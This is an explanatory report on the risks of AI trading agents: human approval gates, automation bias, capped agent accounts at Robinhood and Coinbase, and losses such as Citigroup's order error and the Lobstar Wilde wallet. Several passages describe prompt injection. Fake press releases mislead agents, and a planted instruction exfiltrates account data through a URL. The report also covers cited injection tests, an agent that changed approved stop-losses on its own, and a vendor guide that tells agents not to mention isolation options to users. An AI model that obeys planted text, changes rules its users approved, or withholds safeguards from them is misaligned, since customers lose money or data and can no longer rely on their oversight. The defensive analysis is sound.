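Reviewers can also show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Approving a bad order is an error of commission. A confirmation gate does nothing to prevent a reviewer from missing an inactive stop-loss, which is an error of omission.

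Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 pooled analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Catching a bad trade also takes extra work, since approving takes one tap and checking the company's news takes several minutes.

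The size of automation bias depends on who is reviewing. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result and an incentive to finish quickly. Retail investors fall somewhere in between, because they have their own money at stake but often lack the expertise.

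Reviewers also cannot rely on their own confidence that the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

Adding an explanation to each request may not help, because research cited in *Trusting the Tool* finds that explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. A broker could ask customers how much they would put into a stock before showing them the agent's order. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred and trusted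 designs that didn't force them to decide first, so a broker that competes on convenience has a reason not to ask.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Even a professional can approve an obviously wrong order. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value. Each unit of the index cost about $7,684, so the order was to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

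The trader did check the size of the basket. The field the trader looked at multiplied the number of units by the index price, but a data feed was down that morning and the system used -1 as the price. The field therefore showed -58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which also supervises the firm, reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft warning concerned the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value couldn't be found. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list.

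The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation box then showed the correct value of the remaining orders in a small table. The value was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK".

Seven more orders, worth $7 billion, failed at the next system. A trading algorithm began selling the rest in small pieces, while automatic controls suspended another $163 billion of orders. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

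Better warnings might have helped, but the final box displayed a clear and correct number, and the order still went through. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion in total. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket before any shares were sold.

The trader who had made the error finally caught it at 9:07 a.m., after opening a separate risk system. The trader expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose, but the system showed a fast-growing $800 million position that would gain if prices fell. The second system worked as a check because it calculated the position from the trades themselves, without relying on the faulty field.

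### Why an order ticket can't reveal manipulated information

An order ticket shows the trade an agent proposes but not what the agent read before deciding. Suppose an agent reads a genuine report of strong sales and proposes buying 10 shares of the $50 stock at a limit of $49, for a cost of up to $490. On another day, it reads a fake press release announcing a takeover at $70 a share and proposes the same purchase. The two tickets match in every field, so even a customer who studies them carefully has no more reason to reject the second than the first.

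Tying the approval to a hash of the ticket doesn't help here, because the order was bad from the start. The broker can add facts it can calculate, such as the maximum loss on an option order that looks routine, but it can't calculate whether a press release is genuine.

A reviewer is more likely to catch a clumsy attack. If planted text makes the agent propose spending the whole $2,000 on an unfamiliar stock, a customer who asked for a $500 purchase may well notice. An attacker who understands this would aim for an order that looks ordinary. For example, someone who already owns a thinly traded stock could profit if the same fake news led hundreds of agents to propose small purchases of it, and each customer would see only one reasonable-looking order.

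AllPath's approval screen has the same gap, even though it shows far more than a ticket does. For an order, it shows the rule and the prices, so a reviewer can spot a purchase that no longer makes sense. It doesn't list the sources the agent read when it wrote the rule. For a strategy change, the screen includes the agent's reason, but an agent misled by a fake press release will cite the takeover, which may make the proposal more convincing. Zhang can replay the full record of each nightly session, which has 23 to 44 messages. That is useful for investigating a problem afterward, but few people would read it before approving a $490 order.

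Links to the original sources would make checking easier. Software can also screen what the agent reads. Anthropic scans web pages and other outside material for attempts to hijack its coding agent. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex.

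The test covered hidden instructions that would lead to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. A fake press release can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. If it falsely announces a takeover, an agent that buys the company's stock in response is doing what its customer asked. To catch the mistake, the customer would have to check the announcement against another source, such as the company's website or a stock exchange filing, before approving the order.

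## What waiting for approval costs

An order might wait five minutes while the customer checks a takeover announcement against the company's own website. Waiting for approval has three drawbacks. The price can move before the order goes out, the reason for the trade can become outdated, and the check takes attention the customer could use elsewhere. Price movement is the easiest to see, but for many orders it costs almost nothing on average.

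### How far a price moves during the wait

A stock's volatility describes how widely its returns vary, and investors usually quote it per year. The typical move over a shorter wait is:

annual volatility × √(length of the wait ÷ length of the year)

The formula uses a square root because rises and falls in price partly cancel out, so a wait four times as long produces a typical move only twice as large.

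Suppose the agent proposes a $5,000 order for a stock with 40% annual volatility. The US market is open about 252 days a year for 390 minutes a day, or 98,280 minutes a year. If the customer takes ten minutes to approve the order, the typical price move is 40% × √(10/98,280), or about 0.4%, which is $20 on this order. If approval takes a full trading day, the typical move is 40% × √(1/252), or about 2.5%, which is $126. The price moves by more than these amounts roughly a third of the time.

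This is the most common way to convert risk from one holding period to another, according to *A novel scaling approach for unbiased adjustment of risk estimators* (2023). It assumes that returns are uncorrelated and equally variable throughout, but *On time scaling of semivariance in a jump-diffusion process* (2013) notes that real returns typically aren't. The formula is least reliable around earnings announcements. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) found that the prices of 50 heavily traded US stocks jumped in more than 90% of after-hours sessions with an earnings announcement, compared with about 3% of regular sessions. The price can easily move much more than 2.5% while an order waits through one of those evenings.

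Zhang reproduces a note in which AllPath's agent recorded that approval delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes had put some fills on the wrong side of their trigger prices. A rule to sell shares of the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 filled at $1,038, and a rule to buy them below $1,030 filled at $1,034. These misses of 1.1% and 0.4% are unremarkable, since even a stock with 40% annual volatility typically moves 0.6% over 20 minutes and 1.4% over two hours. The agent also had little reason to save a note about fills at better prices, so the two examples don't show that waiting cost Zhang money on average.

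### When the reason for a trade goes stale

A customer who buys an index fund every month isn't trying to predict its price over the next ten minutes. The price is about as likely to fall during the wait as to rise, so over many orders the gains and losses nearly cancel. A small cost remains because stocks tend to rise over time. At 8% a year, an average trading day adds 0.03%, so buying $5,000 of stock a day late costs about $1.60 on average, and the $126 is the risk around that average.

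Delay costs more when a trade depends on short-lived information. If a trade is worth $20 on average when the agent proposes it and $15 by the time the customer approves it, the delay has cost $5. Fund managers count this as part of implementation shortfall, the gap between what a decision would have earned on paper and what the trades actually earned.

The most valuable information can lose its value within seconds. Christensen and colleagues tested a simple rule that bought a stock or sold it short depending on whether its earnings beat expectations. Between 2008 and 2020, a trade at the quoted buying and selling prices just after the announcement earned 0.72% on average. Waiting five seconds cut this to 0.41%, and longer delays left no statistically significant profit. From 2016, the rule made no significant profit at those prices even without a delay.

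An agent that reads the news online is usually too late for this kind of trade even before it asks for approval. *Track or Follow?* (2026) compared 2,709 news items about earnings with the companies' own filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that 72% of the items appeared after the filing, with a median delay of 32 minutes. The agent then takes time to decide, which is more than four minutes for the widely used TradingAgents framework, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026).

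*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how ten large US stocks moved relative to the market after headlines about them in 2026. Within about the first hour, a stock moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings and guidance news, and 0.09% in the direction of other news. On a $5,000 order, that is $20 and $4.50. These averages are roughly the most an hour's delay could cost, because they are measured from the last price before the headline, when no reader could have traded on the news.

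An agent that traded an hour after earnings or guidance news still earned 0.41% by the next day's close, after costs. The results varied so much that this could easily be chance, so Wang's data don't show whether a trade that late is worth making.

An order drafted overnight may lose nothing by waiting until morning for approval. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) had models read news about S&P 500 companies at 9:15 a.m., with the companies' names hidden. Three commercial models' readings correlated with the price move from the previous close to the open, but not with the move after the open. A customer who approves an order just before the market opens gets the same opening price as one who approved it at midnight, and that price already reflects the news.

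Some reasons for a trade stay valid much longer. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 4.57 million articles by much the same team, found that prices kept drifting for weeks in the direction of news about earnings, dividends, guidance and analyst ratings. Price moves after softer news, such as changes of leadership, tended to reverse. A day's wait for approval therefore takes little away from a trade on earnings or similar news, and it may help someone who was about to buy on exciting news of the softer kind.

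### Why exits are more urgent than entries

While a purchase waits, the customer's money stays in cash and the customer can still decline if the price rises too far, so the worst result is a missed gain. Delaying a sale is riskier because the customer still owns the stock and bears any further loss. If the position involves margin or an uncovered option, that loss can exceed the deposit. Exits also tend to come up when markets are volatile. If the stock's volatility doubles to 80%, the typical one-day move on $5,000 becomes $252.

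One of Wang's results seems to suggest the opposite, because selling quickly wouldn't have helped on average. When agents held a stock with a bad headline in the previous three days, the stock beat the market by 1.09% over the next 20 trading days. But Wang used 56 companies that are large today, which leaves out companies that collapsed along the way, and a stop-loss is mainly meant to limit losses from those.

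AllPath restricts exits less than entries. Its stop-losses can run without approval, and its caps on order value never block orders that close an option position. Zhang reasons that a control that can keep someone from exiting a position is itself a hazard.

### When a gate pays for itself

A confirmation gate is worth using on an order if:

chance the order is bad × chance the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > delay cost + attention cost

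Suppose one order in 100 is bad, the reviewer catches half of the bad orders, and each catch avoids a $1,000 loss. Requiring approval then saves an average of $5 per order (1% × 50% × $1,000). If the delay costs $5 per order and the reviewer spends one minute on each, valued at $20 an hour, approval costs $5.33 per order, 33 cents more than it saves. It would break even if the reviewer caught just over 53% of bad orders.

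Changing the catch rate and the delay cost gives these average gains and losses per order:

| Bad orders caught | No delay cost | $5 delay cost | $20 delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | +$1.07 | −$3.93 | −$18.93 |
| 50% | +$4.67 | −$0.33 | −$15.33 |
| 90% | +$8.67 | +$3.67 | −$11.33 |

If delay costs nothing, requiring approval saves money even if the reviewer catches only 14% of bad orders, which is about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. Delay usually costs a long-term investor close to nothing. If delay costs $20 per order, requiring approval loses money even with a perfect reviewer, because catching every bad order would save only $10 per order.

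Approval is worth its cost when the possible loss is large enough. If a bad order would lose $50,000, a reviewer who catches 14% of bad orders saves an average of $70 per order reviewed, far more than the approval step costs. But the bad orders the reviewer misses still lose an average of $430 per order reviewed. Wang and Saxena point out that human review limits how often an agent acts, not how much one order can lose.

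The calculation leaves out good orders that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer rejects one good order in 20, and each would have earned $20, requiring approval costs about another $1 per order.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler test, which in its basic form compares the cost of a review with the expected harm from an unreviewed action. If the harm is greater, the user should review every action, and if it is smaller, none. In the example, the expected harm is $10 and a review costs $5.33, so the customer should review every order. But this test assumes that a review prevents all the harm. A reviewer who catches half of the bad orders prevents only $5 of it, which is less than the review costs, so the customer should review none.

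In the fuller version of that model, one unreviewed mistake can cause others, as when an agent misreads a holding and bases its next order on the error. Reviewing a sample of actions can then be best. Even when the harm per action is only a third of the review cost, the best policy in the model is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual, and nobody has estimated its parameters from real agents.

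Faster answers also reduce the cost of waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models questions to a person rather than approvals, with a fee for the answer plus a charge for each period of waiting. If a customer has a one-in-ten chance of answering in any given minute, the average wait is ten minutes, which at 50 cents a minute comes to the $5 in the example. Halving the wait cuts the delay cost to $2.50 and lowers the gate's break-even catch rate from 53% to 28%. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that time pressure can make reviews worse, so rushing people could offset some of that gain.

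*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking about more actions can produce a worse outcome. Suppose an agent places 20 orders a day, four of them large. One in 100 orders of either size is bad, and a bad order loses $1,000 if it is large and $50 if it is small. A tired reviewer who sees all 20 orders and catches 30% of the bad ones prevents an average of $14.40 in losses a day, while a reviewer who sees only the four large orders and catches 60% of the bad ones prevents $24.

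The higher catch rate is an assumption, and the participants in Yan's experiment didn't become stricter when they had fewer requests. If the rate stays at 30%, reviewing only the large orders prevents $12 in losses a day. Reviewing the 16 small ones as well would prevent another $2.40 but take $5.28 worth of attention, so reviewing them still wouldn't be worthwhile.

### Cheaper ways to ask

A limit price with some tolerance caps the cost of waiting for approval but does not shorten the wait. For the $50 stock, the customer might approve a limit of $50.25, 0.5% above the current price. Under the volatility formula, the chance that the price is above the limit when approval arrives is about 11% after ten minutes and 42% after a full trading day.

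With a limit order, the customer can't be certain of trading. The order probably fills if the agent was wrong about the stock, but if the agent was right, the price may already have moved past the limit. A limit on a sale can be dangerous because the customer may be left holding the stock throughout a market decline.

Another option is to require approval only above a certain order size, which saves attention on small orders. Suppose a bad order loses 20% of its value, as in the earlier example, and approval therefore saves an average of 0.1% of each order. With no delay cost, that saving exceeds the 33 cents of attention on any order above $330. But if the trade depends on fresh news, the delay cost also grows with the order. A delay cost of $5 on a $5,000 order is 0.1%, which cancels the saving at every order size, so no threshold would make approval worthwhile.

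Orders below the threshold get no review, and an agent may be able to split a large order into small ones. Order size can also be a poor measure of risk, as with the put option in the earlier example, so a threshold based on the maximum loss would work better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests other reasons to ask for approval, such as an action the agent hasn't taken before or doubt about what the user meant. A broker could require approval for the first order in any new stock, however small.

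*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Proving that a trading agent is reliable would take a long time. An agent that gets one order in 100 wrong has a 61% chance of completing 50 orders without a mistake. It takes about 300 orders without a mistake to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%. Even then, a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to text planted to manipulate it.

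The *Consensus* also lists batch review, in which a person considers several actions together. A customer who sees all the day's proposals may notice that three individually sensible purchases would put half the account into chip stocks. But a morning proposal may wait most of a trading day, during which the value of a $5,000 order typically moves by up to $126. The delay hardly matters for a monthly rebalancing, but it is bad for a stop-loss. A button that approves the whole batch also makes it easy to skip the details, as Citigroup's trader did.

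Pre-approved rules, like the AllPath rules that send orders immediately, remove the wait when the trade happens, but the customer gives up the chance to reconsider after bad news. This is usually worthwhile for stop-losses, because the customer can choose the price calmly in advance.

But the rule has to stay as the customer approved it. Zhang reports that while AllPath's nightly changes were taking effect automatically, the agent moved four stops closer to the market price and five further away. A customer who had approved only the original stop would know little about the one now in force.

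Requests also need a time limit, and the broker has to decide whether to cancel or execute an order if the customer doesn't answer. If the broker cancels it, a sleeping customer avoids a bad purchase but may be left holding a falling stock. If the broker executes it, the customer can stop a bad order only by objecting before the deadline. Under that rule, a customer who sees 40% of requests in time and catches half of the bad orders among them stops 20% of bad orders overall. Confirmation then saves $2 per order, instead of the $5 it would save if the customer saw every request in time, and orders still wait for an answer or the deadline. An attacker could also place an order in the middle of the night, when the customer is unlikely to see the request.

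The better default is to cancel unanswered purchases and carry out exits that the customer set up in advance. A sale that the agent proposes itself should still wait for the customer's approval, because otherwise a fake report of bad news could trigger sales in many accounts while their owners were asleep.

### Friction in trading apps

Missing a trade may benefit some customers, although the break-even calculation counts it as a cost. The Behavioural Insights Team, which has studied trading apps with Ontario's securities regulator, says that people who trade less generally do better. An approval request that makes a customer reconsider a pointless trade could therefore save money even when the order contains no mistake.

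Small changes to an app can affect how much people trade. The Ontario regulator, OSC (2022), ran a randomized trial of points for trading and lists of popular stocks. People who received points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than the control group, according to Insurance Portal's *Regulator draws attention to gamification techniques used to influence retail investors*. The FCA's *Digital engagement practices* tested flashing prices, push notifications, a leaderboard, and points with a prize draw in an online experiment with more than 9,000 people. It found that such features can increase trading and risk-taking.

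Data from real accounts is harder to interpret. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) summarizes an FCA study in which customers of apps with more of these features had significantly worse returns. But those apps also attract younger, lower-income customers who trade more often, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*. The features may therefore not explain the whole difference in returns.

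The OSC and FCA experiments tested features that encourage trading, and an approval step might not reduce trading by a similar amount. A person who has to fill in another screen may lose interest in a trade, but an agent can keep sending proposals, and the customer only has to tap "approve".

The design of the approval screen can also affect what the user decides. According to JD Supra, the OSC's list of techniques includes "selective deployment of friction costs", which means making some actions easier than others. A broker that earns money from trading could let users approve a trade with one tap but require three taps to reject it.

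Brokers could test the effect directly. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* encourages trading platforms to run their own A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of customers see different versions of an app. A broker could add a five-minute pause before each purchase for some customers with agents, then compare their trading, losses and returns with those of other customers with agents.

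## How a separate, capped account for an agent works

A separate, capped account limits losses even when nobody is reviewing the agent's orders. If a customer with $100,000 puts $5,000 into one, the agent can't sell the other $95,000 of investments or spend the proceeds. How firmly that limit holds depends largely on who can move money into and out of the account.

### Robinhood's Agentic account

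A Robinhood customer must have an ordinary individual account in good standing before opening an account for an agent. Each customer can have up to ten individual accounts, including the agent's. To use an outside agent, the customer adds Robinhood's connection to Claude, Codex or another application and signs in on a desktop computer, where Robinhood prompts them to open the agent's account. According to Finder, the agent's account has no minimum deposit and can't be a retirement account.

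The customer then moves money into the account. In June, Robinhood listed ten tools for outside agents. One places stock orders, another cancels them, and the rest look up information or simulate an order. None can transfer money, so an agent with these tools can't add funds to its own account or send them to someone else. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, but Finder reports that agents still can't transfer, stake or lend crypto.

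The only thing agents can change outside the account is the customer's watchlists. *Robinhood Agentic Trading MCP server*, a catalogue of the tools by the software vendor PolicyLayer, lists two that edit them. These edits don't directly lose the customer money, but an agent misled by planted text could add a stock to a list the customer consults for their own trades.

The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. Under Robinhood's employee test terms, orders the agent has already submitted stay open, as they do when the customer turns approvals back on. The shares also stay in the account. If the agent was checking prices and planned to sell at $45, it will no longer place that order. A customer who disconnects an agent during a market fall therefore has to cancel any unwanted orders and decide what to do with the shares.

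### What the agent can read

Robinhood keeps the agent's money separate from the customer's other money. However, an outside agent can still read the account numbers, positions, balances and transactions of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including the full order history.

Robinhood's agent credit card, launched on the same day, gives the agent less access. By default, the agent can use one virtual card and can't see the customer's main card number or any other Robinhood account information. The trading agent presumably gets more access because customers want it to analyze their whole portfolio. An agent that can see only a $5,000 account can't warn a customer that they own too much of one stock in another account.

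That access could expose the customer's information even if the agent never trades. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to copy the customer's balances and recent trades into a web address and open it. If the agent can browse the web and obeys, whoever runs the site at that address receives the information. The customer isn't asked to approve anything because the agent hasn't placed an order, and the $5,000 cap doesn't limit what the agent can reveal. The thief can't withdraw money with this information alone, but could recite last week's trades to sound much more convincing when calling the customer and pretending to work for Robinhood.

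The agent can also give bad advice about the other $95,000. If a fake press release fools it, it might recommend that the customer buy the stock in their main account, where the customer can place an order of any size.

Once the data reaches an outside AI provider, that provider's terms govern it. Robinhood's terms for the employee test of its in-app agent bar Anthropic, which provided the model for the test, from training on the data. The customer terms may differ. Disconnecting an agent stops it from reading new data but doesn't retrieve what the provider already has.

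### Coinbase: isolation as an option

Coinbase can also hide a customer's other holdings from an agent. When it launched Coinbase for Agents in June, it let customers choose between an isolated portfolio with this restriction and their main account. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* quotes the company as saying its goal is an isolated subaccount for every agent.

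Isolation is still optional. To set it up, the customer creates a portfolio on Coinbase's website, moves money into it and selects only that portfolio when connecting the agent. Coinbase recommends in its customer documentation that they set up the portfolio before connecting. But in its set-up guide for agents, Coinbase tells them to explain dedicated portfolios only if the user asks about limiting access or about finding or creating portfolios, and adds, "Don't bring this up otherwise." A customer who relies on the agent for set-up instructions may therefore never learn that the option exists.

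An isolated portfolio can hold only spot crypto, meaning coins the customer owns outright. US futures can be traded only in the customer's default portfolio, so anyone who wants an agent to trade them has to give it access to that portfolio as well.

Customers can also limit the value of each order and the total value of all orders in any 24 hours, and the agent can't change these limits. With limits of $500 and $1,000, a malfunctioning agent can place at most two $500 orders in 24 hours. If the customer sets no limits, Coinbase doesn't cap orders. Actual spending can exceed these limits, because Coinbase values an order before fees, and a market order can fill for more than the estimate. The limits don't apply to closing a position or to transfers between the customer's own portfolios.

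It is less clear whether customers can restrict which assets an agent buys. Finder's comparison of five platforms lists asset permissions among Coinbase's safeguards, but Coinbase's documentation describes no such setting. Coinbase's agents can trade more than 900 currency pairs.

Customers who use Coinbase's command-line software connect the agent with an API key, a credential that identifies a program to the exchange. A key can cover a single portfolio and has separate permissions for viewing, trading and transferring. The safest choice for a trading agent is a key that can view and trade in one portfolio but can't transfer. However, Coinbase tells customers to enable both trading and transfers during set-up.

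Even with the transfer permission, the agent can move money only between the customer's own portfolios. But if the key also covers the main portfolio, the agent could presumably refill its own account, and the customer would no longer control how much is at risk.

Coinbase's tools don't let an agent withdraw crypto or cash, except to buy market data from a list of approved providers. Each purchase can cost up to 5 USDC (a digital coin worth about a dollar), and the money comes from the customer's main balance, outside the agent's portfolio. A budget typed into the chat is only an instruction to the model, so an agent stuck in a loop could make 100 purchases and spend $500 unless another account control stopped it.

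Webull offers less separation than either company. According to Finder, it connects agents directly to the customer's primary account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate one. If the customer keeps $100,000 in that primary account, the agent can trade with all of it.

### Lobstar Wilde and permission to send money

An agent that can send money can lose it without making a trade. On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money on X.

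Two days later, the agent sent every token it had to a man who had asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus. Pash explained the mistake in a blog post, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. A software error had crashed the agent's session, and when he started a new one, the agent reread its old conversations. This restored its habit of giving tokens away, but not the information that it already owned 52 million of them. To meet the man's request, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance. It treated all 52 million as part of that purchase and sent them all.

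Despite its title, the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes the agent losing only its memecoins, worth $441,000 at the market price. The agent's post, which ForkLog reproduced, put the figure at a quarter of a million. The recipient sold the coins for only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, probably because there weren't enough buyers. Pash says the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day because of fees from trading in the token.

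Finder lists precautions for brokerage customers, including a dedicated account and manual approval, and concludes that none would have stopped this mistake. But an agent limited to Robinhood's or Coinbase's tools couldn't have made it, because those tools offer no way to send tokens to a stranger. For agents that need to make payments, Circle, which issues USDC, offers wallets with transfer limits and lists of approved recipients. A $500 transfer limit would have allowed the $300 gift and blocked the transfer of 52 million tokens.

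Preventing withdrawals from an agent's account doesn't stop an attacker from taking money through an ordinary purchase. Suppose the attacker owns most of the supply of an obscure coin worth about one cent and offers 100,000 coins for sale at five cents each. The attacker then plants a message that persuades the agent to buy them all for $5,000. The attacker now has the $5,000, and the agent's account holds coins worth about $1,000 on paper, and probably less if it tries to sell them. Restricting the agent to a few heavily traded coins, such as bitcoin and ether, would block the trade.

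### The most a cash-only account can lose

If the agent pays in full for everything it buys and never sells anything it doesn't own, the most the customer can lose through its trading is:

first deposit + all later top-ups

Investments bought this way can become worthless, but they can't leave the customer owing money. Borrowing on margin or selling uncovered options can leave the customer in debt, and Robinhood's employee test terms allow the agent's account to be a margin account.

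The top-ups are easy to overlook. Suppose a customer with $100,000 puts $5,000 into the agent's account and twice refills it to $5,000 after losses:

| Event | Account value | Total paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Customer deposits $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Agent loses 60% | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Customer adds $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Agent loses half | $2,500 | $8,000 |
| Customer adds $2,500 | $5,000 | $10,500 |

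The customer has lost $5,500 so far and could still lose the remaining $5,000, for a maximum loss of $10,500. That is more than twice the original deposit, although the account never held more than $5,000. If the agent had lost everything before each refill, the customer would have paid in $15,000.

Automatic deposits raise the most a customer can lose, even though the customer makes no new decision. A $500 monthly transfer adds $6,000 a year and continues even when the agent is losing money. A customer who wants to risk only $5,000 has to cap the total they ever deposit. Withdrawals lower the maximum loss. If a $5,000 deposit grows to $8,000 and the customer withdraws $3,000, they can lose at most $2,000 of the original deposit.

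If the customer leaves gains in the account, the agent can lose those as well. If an account grows from $5,000 to $8,000 and then falls to zero, the customer loses the $5,000 they deposited and $3,000 in gains. In an extreme case, Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens with a market value almost nine times Pash's $50,000 deposit. It could give away that much because strangers had given it the tokens.

The deposit doesn't limit how much the agent trades, because the agent can use the same money repeatedly. Finder reports that about 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, or about $8,000 each. Those accounts held $250 million in late October, or roughly $1,250 each.

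The research lab nof1 gave AI models fixed stakes in a series of contests called Alpha Arena. In the first season, six models received $10,000 each to trade crypto perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. According to *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), nobody intervened, and the models could only bet on a price rising, bet on it falling, hold a position or close one. They could not transfer money.

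Four of the six models had lost money when the season ended on November 3, 2025, according to the crypto news site ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. ForkLog reports that GPT-5 finished last with $4,126, a loss of $5,874 in just over two weeks. If nof1 had topped GPT-5's account up to $10,000 and let it continue, the most it could have lost in total would have risen to $15,874. Perpetuals allow bets larger than the stake, so the cash-only formula doesn't strictly apply, but exchanges normally close a losing position before it uses up the trader's collateral.

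Grok 4.20 won the next season, which ended in early December, with an average gain of 12% across four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. An earlier Grok model had lost 58% in the first season. Both the model and the market had changed, and each season lasted only about two weeks, so a good result in one season is a poor reason to give an agent more money.

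### Taxes, legal responsibility and market risk

The agent's account belongs to the customer, so the customer owes tax on its gains. Suppose the agent makes $4,000 on short-term trades in December and then loses everything in January. At a 24% tax rate, the customer owes $960 on the December gains and has to pay it from other money. The January losses count toward the following year's taxes.

The agent's purchases can also affect the tax on the customer's own trades. Under the US wash-sale rule, an investor who sells a stock at a loss can't deduct that loss immediately if they buy the same stock in any of their accounts within 30 days before or after the sale.

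For example, the customer buys 100 shares at $50 in their main account and sells them at $40, for a loss of $1,000. Ten days later, the agent buys 100 shares of the same stock at $41. The customer can't deduct the $1,000 yet. They add it to the cost of the agent's shares, which raises that cost from $41 to $51 a share for tax purposes, and get the tax benefit when the agent sells them. At a 24% rate, this postpones a tax saving of $240. If the agent buys only 10 shares, the postponed saving is $24.

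An agent told to buy a stock whenever it drops 2% is especially likely to cause a wash sale, because people also tend to sell for tax losses after a price falls. US brokers generally have to report wash sales only within a single account, so the customer may have to find those that span two accounts. Robinhood's agent can read the order history of the customer's other accounts, so the customer could tell it to check for recent sales at a loss before buying.

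The $5,000 cap also doesn't limit the customer's legal responsibility. If the agent buys a thinly traded stock while the customer is selling it from their main account, the two orders could match, and the customer would be trading with themselves. Regulators may investigate such trades because manipulators use them to make a stock look more popular than it is. Robinhood's terms for its employee test make the user responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, even if unintended. The customer might have to pay any fine from the other $95,000.

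The two accounts can also lose money for the same reason. Suppose the customer's main account includes $40,000 of chip stocks, and the agent puts its whole $5,000 into chip stocks too. If chip stocks fall 30%, the customer loses $13,500, of which only $1,500 is in the agent's account. The cap limited what the agent could lose, but the customer had 45% of their money in one industry. An agent that can read both accounts could have warned them, while an agent with an isolated portfolio would need the customer to tell it what they own elsewhere.

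## How losses can exceed the money set aside

An agent that borrows money, sells borrowed shares or sells options can lose more than its account holds, and the customer owes the difference.

The general disclosures at the bottom of Robinhood's overview state that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Robinhood's other descriptions make this easy to miss. The risk warning on the same page mentions "the possible loss of your entire investment", which sounds like the worst case, and a company post quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* says that agents trade from a dedicated account "using only the funds you deposit".

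### Borrowed money and short sales

Suppose the agent's account holds $5,000, and the agent borrows another $5,000 to buy $10,000 of stock. If the stock falls 60%, the shares are worth $4,000, but the customer still owes $5,000. After selling the shares to repay the loan, the customer has lost the whole deposit and still owes $1,000, plus interest.

Brokers try to prevent this by selling the shares early. Robinhood's *With margin investing enabled, why do I have an account deficit?* warns that if an account falls below its minimums, the broker may sell some or all of the customer's securities, with or without the customer's approval. If the customer's own money must make up at least 25% of the holding's value, the account reaches that level when the shares fall by a third, to about $6,667. If the broker sells them then, it recovers its loan and the customer keeps about $1,667. But if the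 stock opens 60% lower after overnight news, the broker has no chance to sell on the way down.

An agent may also borrow heavily because it is wrong about what it owns. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment called TradeTrap, in which researchers fed a stock-trading agent false information about the state of its account. In simulated trading, a 0.91% gain became a 61.02% loss, and the agent's "position utilization" rose from about 21% to 647%. If that figure compares holdings with the account's value, the agent held more than six times what it could buy with its own money. A cash-only account would have rejected the agent's orders once the money ran out.

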